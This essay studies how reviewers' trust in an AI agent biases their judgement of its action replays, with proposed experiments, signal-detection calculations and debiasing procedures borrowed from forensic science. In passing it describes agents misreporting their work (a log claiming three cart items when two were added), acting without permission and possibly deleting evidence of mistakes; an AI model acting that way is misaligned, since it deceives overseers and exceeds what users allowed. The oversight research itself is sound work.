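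People who trust an AI system highly may still check its work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate a task to it fully, verify its work or reject its help. People who trusted it more tended to delegate more (a correlation of 0.52), but in 79% of the high-trust trials, they still chose to verify the work or reject the help.

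Whether people step in may depend more on what they can recognise than on how they feel about the agent. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents in four ways. The method of supervision had a clearer effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected the ones they could see. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

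### When a language model does the reviewing

Companies can also have a language model review an agent's log. If the log comes with a label stating who produced it, the label could influence the model's verdict much as it could a person's, because the model processes the label and the log as one text. That influence might be legitimate, if the label gives accurate information about how often that source makes mistakes, or it might reflect a prejudice the model picked up in training.

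Oh and colleagues found that AI reviewers and people weigh agents' behaviour differently, though they did not vary the stated source. They had two language models rate how trustworthy various agents would seem to their users. The ratings depended mostly on how well an agent did its tasks and little on whether it acted without permission. For example, the AI reviewers gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was, although it matched users' preferences about acting alone only 52% of the time. In the human study, a single unauthorised action sharply reduced trust. Researchers therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer will respond to an agent's reputation as a person would.

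Label effects are easier to test in models than in people. A model can judge the same log twice, with a different name for the AI each time, and have no memory of the first reading, whereas a person would remember what happens in the log.

### How far police footage is a guide

Intent is ambiguous in both kinds of recording. The Minneapolis videos show a car moving forward but not why, and a screenshot may show an agent deleting a file but not whether the instruction called for it. Thirteen of the 22 participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. A reviewer who trusts the agent may take the deletion for routine tidying, while one who distrusts it may suspect it of removing evidence of a mistake.

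Replays often come with the agent's own account, which can be misleading. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two. The log plays much the same role as an arresting officer's report. In North Carolina, prosecutors' trust in police reports seemed to matter less once they also had body-camera footage. If the same is true of agents, prior trust will affect reviewers who read only the summary more than those who look at the screenshots.

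Reviewers may also have a stake in the verdict. A manager who chose the agent would like it to have behaved well, while an employee who fears it will replace her might prefer that it had behaved badly. Someone who approves the agent's work may be blamed if that work fails. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of reviewers said unclear ownership would make them pause over an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

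Group loyalty is probably weaker for agents than for the police. Attitudes to the police are tied to politics, race and personal history, but few people have comparable ties to office software, and some have no history with agents. None of the 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had previously used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, or anything comparable. But loyalty doesn't need much history, since even randomly assigned teams affected how people judged the staged fight. Engineers who built an agent, or workers who campaigned against it, have much more reason to take sides than people randomly assigned to a team.

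Checking can settle many disagreements about an agent. A reviewer can rerun the code, open the file the agent changed or compare the booking with the instruction, whereas nobody can rerun a car chase to see whether Victor Harris would have hit someone. But checking takes time. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A reviewer who already trusts the agent may see no reason to spend the extra five minutes. Some questions remain matters of judgment even after checking, such as whether the agent should have asked before spending the money.

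An agent's track record is legitimate evidence, and it can justify large differences between reviewers' judgments. Suppose one reviewer has used an agent on simple tasks, where it made a serious error in 2% of runs, and another has used it on difficult tasks, where it did so in 20%. They watch the same replay, which contains something five times as likely in a faulty run as in a good one. By Bayes' rule, the first reviewer should put the chance that the run was faulty at 9%, and the second at 56%. Both weigh the replay without bias, but at least one started with the wrong error rate for this task.

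With an agent, a company may be able to find out which figure is right by counting errors in earlier runs of the same kind. That is harder with a police officer's conduct, because people disagree about which past arrests were proper. But an agent's record can become outdated overnight if the developer replaces the underlying model. A reviewer who still relies on last month's error rate may then trust the agent too much or too little, even with no wish to see it succeed or fail.

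## How replay reviewers could be tested, and what may reduce the effect

Researchers could test whether an agent's reputation changes what reviewers report about a replay by telling reviewers different things about the agent's record before they judge the same replays.

### An experiment with replays

The researchers would first measure how much each participant trusts AI agents, preferably weeks before the review. They would then tell a random half that the agent had made a serious error in 2 of its last 100 runs, and tell the rest that it had done so in 20.

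The test would use three kinds of replay. In clean replays, the agent does what the user asked. In plainly faulty replays, it breaks an explicit instruction, for example by sending an email that the user asked to check first. The fault is clear in one of the screenshots, but a hurried reviewer may not open it. In ambiguous replays, the instruction has more than one reasonable reading, as when a user asks the agent to tidy a shared folder and it deletes some old drafts. The researchers would know the right answers for the clean and faulty replays because they would produce them.

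Both descriptions of the agent have to be believable, so the researchers should test them beforehand, as the Cultural Cognition Project did with its two stories about the protest. They should also ask participants at the end what they remember about the agent's record, because we can't learn much from a label that participants overlooked.

For each replay, participants would first answer factual questions, such as whether the agent sent the email before the user approved it and which screenshot shows this. They would then say whether the agent had acted acceptably and whether they would flag the run for investigation. People who give a verdict first may pick facts to support it. US civil courts sometimes use the same order and ask jurors to answer written questions of fact before reaching a judgment.

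A third group could hear about the record after watching a replay but before answering, as in the order test suggested earlier for the protest film.

This design would not separate prior belief from motive, because the error rate gives reviewers information. To study motive, researchers could leave out the record and randomly assign some reviewers to a team that gets a bonus if the agent is adopted.

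### Sensitivity and criterion

If reviewers who trust the agent catch fewer faults than reviewers who distrust it, they may be worse at telling good runs from bad ones, or they may just need more evidence before they flag a fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures these two differences separately.

The calculation starts from two shares. *H* is the share of faulty replays that reviewers flag, and *F* is the share of clean replays that they flag. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then:

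*sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2*

A reviewer who flags clean and faulty replays equally often has a *d′* of 0, and a higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling them apart. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag replays, and a negative *c* means they flag readily. Here is an invented example.

| Reviewers | Faulty replays flagged (*H*) | Clean replays flagged (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
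|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Distrusting | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |

The two groups are about equally good at telling faulty replays from clean ones, but the distrusting group flags replays on weaker signs of a fault. This difference is not visible in the percentage of correct answers alone. If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, the trusting reviewers judge 885 runs correctly and the distrusting reviewers only about 708. The distrusting reviewers miss only seven or eight faulty runs, compared with 20 for the trusting reviewers, but they wrongly flag 190 more clean runs. Which group a company should prefer depends on how serious a missed fault is.

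Forensic scientists worry about the same kind of shift. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how a fingerprint examiner who has seen photographs of mutilated victims may unconsciously need less similarity to declare a match. It also reports a model by Bill Thompson in which small changes in the required similarity have large effects on accuracy, and lowering it can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

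However, reviewers can differ in criterion without being biased, because a sensible reviewer flags more readily when faults are common. If a missed fault and a needless flag are equally bad, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds that a run is clean, divided by *d′*. When *d′* is 1.55, this is about 2.5 for an agent that fails in 2% of runs and 0.9 for one that fails in 20%. Ideal reviewers who believed those records would differ by 1.6. The groups in the example differ by less than 0.8, so if they had been given those records, they would have reacted too weakly.

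The ambiguous replays have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't calculate *H* or *F* for them and would instead compare how often each group flags them. They would also look for effects on the factual items. These should be small, because an agent's error rate should hardly matter to someone looking at a screenshot of the sent email.

### How many reviewers it would take

If reviewers flagged 60% of the ambiguous replays under one label and 50% under the other, researchers would need about 385 independent judgements per label, or 770 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the label's effect is 10 percentage points larger for trusting reviewers than for distrusting ones would take about four times as many judgements, or roughly 3,080. That test compares four averages instead of two, each from a smaller share of the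 sample, so chance affects the result more.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because a lenient reviewer is lenient about most replays. If any two of a reviewer's judgements have a correlation of 0.1, twelve judgements provide about as much information as six independent ones. At that correlation, if each reviewer judged twelve ambiguous replays, the simple comparison would need about 135 reviewers, and the comparison of trusting and distrusting reviewers would need about 540.

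It would also be better to make several dozen replays and give each reviewer a random selection. If everyone judged the same four, a label effect might depend on some peculiarity of one of them.

### Hiding the record until the facts are on paper

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for the effect of trust on replay review, and even for ordinary video the evidence is thin.

| Remedy | Tested on video of a disputed event? | Tested elsewhere? |
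|---|---|---|
| Hide the background until viewers have recorded the facts | Only indirectly, by adding misleading information to police footage | Yes, with death investigators |
| Tell viewers where to look | Yes, but it did not remove the effect of attitudes | Not covered here |
| Warn viewers about bias | Apparently not | Yes, with written research |
| Ask viewers to consider the opposite | Apparently not | Yes, with written research |
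| Have viewers deliberate, or mix the panel | Apparently not | Yes, with mock and online juries |
| Present the evidence in a way that affirms viewers' identity | Apparently not | Yes, with information about risks |

The first remedy comes from forensic science, where researchers have repeatedly found that background information affects examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

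A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure to protect DNA analysts from such effects, and other forensic fields have since adapted it. Examiners study the evidence and record what they find before they receive other relevant information. *Biased and Biasing* recommends the same order for video, with a detective or prosecutor watching camera recordings before reading what eyewitnesses said.

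Whether people see the autopsy photographs or the story first matters less to the final verdict than one might hope. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave four cases of a single gunshot wound to 252 people involved in death investigation, many of them medical examiners or forensic pathologists. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs for each case, with a story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. In one case, a security guard had shot a coworker and then met police officers outside. In the suicide version, she exchanged fire with the officers, who lost sight of her behind a car and then heard a single shot. In the homicide version, she refused to drop her gun and began to raise it, and the officers opened fire. Some participants saw the autopsy photographs first and others saw the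 story first, and they gave a verdict after each. The table shows the total number of suicide and homicide verdicts across all four cases.

| Story, and what participants saw first | First verdict: suicide / homicide | Final verdict: suicide / homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide story, autopsy first | 18 / 66 | 94 / 5 |
| Suicide story, story first | 69 / 7 | 59 / 20 |
| Homicide story, autopsy first | 16 / 76 | 6 / 99 |
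| Homicide story, story first | 1 / 95 | 4 / 82 |

Participants who had seen only the autopsy photographs leaned strongly towards homicide, but once they had heard the story, nearly all their suicide and homicide verdicts matched it. Judging the photographs first did not stop the story from influencing the final verdict. The suicide story even seems to have had more influence when it came second, but almost half of the final answers were missing, so small differences between the rows mean little.

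That isn't necessarily bias, because a photograph of a wound often can't show who fired, and the story about the security guard practically gave the answer. The first reading is still useful because it leaves a dated record. If a reviewer writes "sent the email without approval" and changes it to "approval unclear" after learning that the agent has an excellent reputation, a colleague can see the change and ask why. Dror and colleagues recommend recording what information a decision-maker had and when, partly because people are poor at reconstructing how they reached a conclusion.

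Some evidence from police video supports hiding the agent's summary too. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) showed people body-camera footage and tested how misinformation from the officer and news of the outcome affected their memory of the event. A later survey by Jones and colleagues cites this work as showing that people remember such footage differently depending on what else they are told. An agent's closing message that "all three items are in the cart" could affect a reviewer in the same way.

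Hiding an agent's name has limits. Regular users may recognise its style, and reviewers at a company with only one agent will know which agent it is. Reviewers will also still know that an AI did the work, so hiding the name can't remove a general liking or distrust of AI.

### Warnings, and considering the opposite

It's easy to warn reviewers that their attitudes may affect their judgement, but people tend to think such warnings apply to others. In the survey by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves more objective than the average American sometimes rated police officers that way too, depending on their attitude to the police. They also rated the statement that by paying very close attention, "I can prevent my worldview from affecting my understanding". The eye-tracking experiments suggest that close attention doesn't prevent this, since attitudes mattered most among people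 who looked at the officer a lot.

Reviewers also can't tell from a warning how far to adjust. A trusting reviewer who is told she may be too lenient can respond by flagging more runs overall. That would lower her criterion without improving her sensitivity, so she would catch more faults but also flag more clean runs.

Asking people to consider the opposite gives them a more specific task than telling them to be objective. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed research on whether it deters murder. Readers still favoured studies that agreed with them when told to be as objective as possible, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite.

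A replay reviewer could ask herself whether she would have written the same thing if the agent had a terrible record, and then whether she would have if it had an excellent one. Both questions matter because a reviewer who only looks for reasons to flag a run will usually find some. The method may work less well on replays than on written research, where a reader can reread a paragraph with the question in mind. A reviewer who never opened the important screenshot can't reconsider it unless the question prompts her to open it.

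### Discussion and mixed pairs

Discussion can help if one reviewer noticed something that another missed. It can also make a group more confident in what most of its members already thought. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, researchers reconvened the same juries on similar cases, changing the members' pseudonyms so that they wouldn't recognize each other. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion had strengthened the initial majority's opinion. A panel made up mostly of an agent's admirers might therefore be consistently lenient.

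Mixing reviewers with different attitudes might reduce the effect, but the relevant experiments mixed people by race. Samuel Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, found that racially mixed mock juries exchanged a wider range of information about the trial of a Black defendant than all-white juries did. White jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors when they served on mixed juries. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study of 433 people who watched a mock trial and deliberated in groups of four to seven. Diverse juries had more sophisticated discussions but were no better at distinguishing a strong case from a weak one, because all the juries did that well.

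Suppose the invented trusting and distrusting reviewers from earlier judge each replay separately, their errors are unrelated, and the company investigates if either flags it. Together they would catch 94% of faulty replays and flag 37% of clean ones, which is a *d′* of 1.89, compared with about 1.55 for either alone. But two trusting reviewers would do almost as well, with a *d′* of 1.87, so most of the gain comes from having a second, independent review.

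Pairing reviewers with opposed attitudes would help more than pairing like-minded ones if like-minded reviewers tend to miss the same things, which seems plausible but is untested for replays. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot, which would reduce the gain from any pair. Either way, reviewers should write down their findings before they talk, since discussion can remove the independence that makes a second reviewer useful.

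### Remedies from legal scholarship

In their 2012 article on the protest experiment, Kahan and colleagues mainly ask for legal rules that take psychology into account. In an extract published by the Cultural Cognition Project, they argue that an ideal standard has little value if applying it "defies the capacities of constitutional decisionmakers". Secunda quotes them in *Cognitive Illiberalism and Institutional Debiasing Strategies* as saying that judges resist some biases better than lay people when doing the distinctive tasks of their profession. That is a reason to prefer trained reviewers, but only for the kind of task they trained for.

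Secunda takes more specific techniques from Kahan's other work. Judges should show humility about their own perceptions. They should acknowledge in their opinions that a hard question has no fully satisfactory answer, which Kahan calls *aporia*. They should also use *expressive overdetermination*, which means writing decisions in which people with opposed values can each find something that affirms their outlook. *Cultural cognition theory doesn't deny the possibility of reasoned engagement with evidence* (Blackman, 2012) quotes Kahan's related point that people consider unwelcome evidence more openly when it comes in a form that affirms their group identity.

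These techniques mostly address how people receive a decision. Secunda accepts that humility and aporia need not change the outcome of a case. A report on an agent's failure could use them by stating which points the replay doesn't settle, which might make the report easier for the agent's supporters to accept. That wouldn't help a reviewer notice the failure. Affirming identity might help with that, if a manager who chose the agent came to see finding its faults as part of managing it well, but nobody seems to have tried this with replays.

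### Bringing the record back

Hiding an agent's record removes useful information, because past performance is a legitimate reason to expect a good or bad run. Some forensic scientists similarly object that context makes examiners more accurate. The arguments for and against hiding the record are easier to reconcile if reviewers decide what the agent did separately from whether the run was faulty. An error rate doesn't show whether the agent clicked "Send" before asking, but it helps estimate whether an odd-looking run was faulty.

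An expanded version of sequential unmasking therefore controls when examiners get relevant information instead of withholding it for good. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet that helps laboratories do this in their casework. A replay reviewer could follow a similar sequence:

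1. Read the user's instruction, go through the screenshots and the log of actions without the agent's name or commentary, and write down what happened, with step numbers.
2. Estimate how much more likely such a replay would be if the run was faulty than if it was clean.
3. Read the agent's own explanation and note any change to the first two answers, with the reason.
4. Look up the error rate for the same version of the agent on the same kind of task, combine it with the estimate, and decide whether to flag the run.

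The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the reviewer thinks a faulty run is five times as likely as a sound one to produce this replay, and 4% of comparable runs are faulty, the odds of a fault rise from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of about 17%. The threshold for flagging a run depends on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to investigate needlessly. If it is nine times as bad, the company should flag any run with more than a 10% chance of being faulty, including this one.

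Few reviewers will estimate a likelihood ratio well by eye at first. Companies could help them calibrate by mixing in replays with known faults and showing them their *H* and *F* afterwards. This would take a fair number of planted faults, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 40% to 80%. The full sequence also takes longer than an ordinary review, so it makes most sense for runs where a missed error would be expensive.
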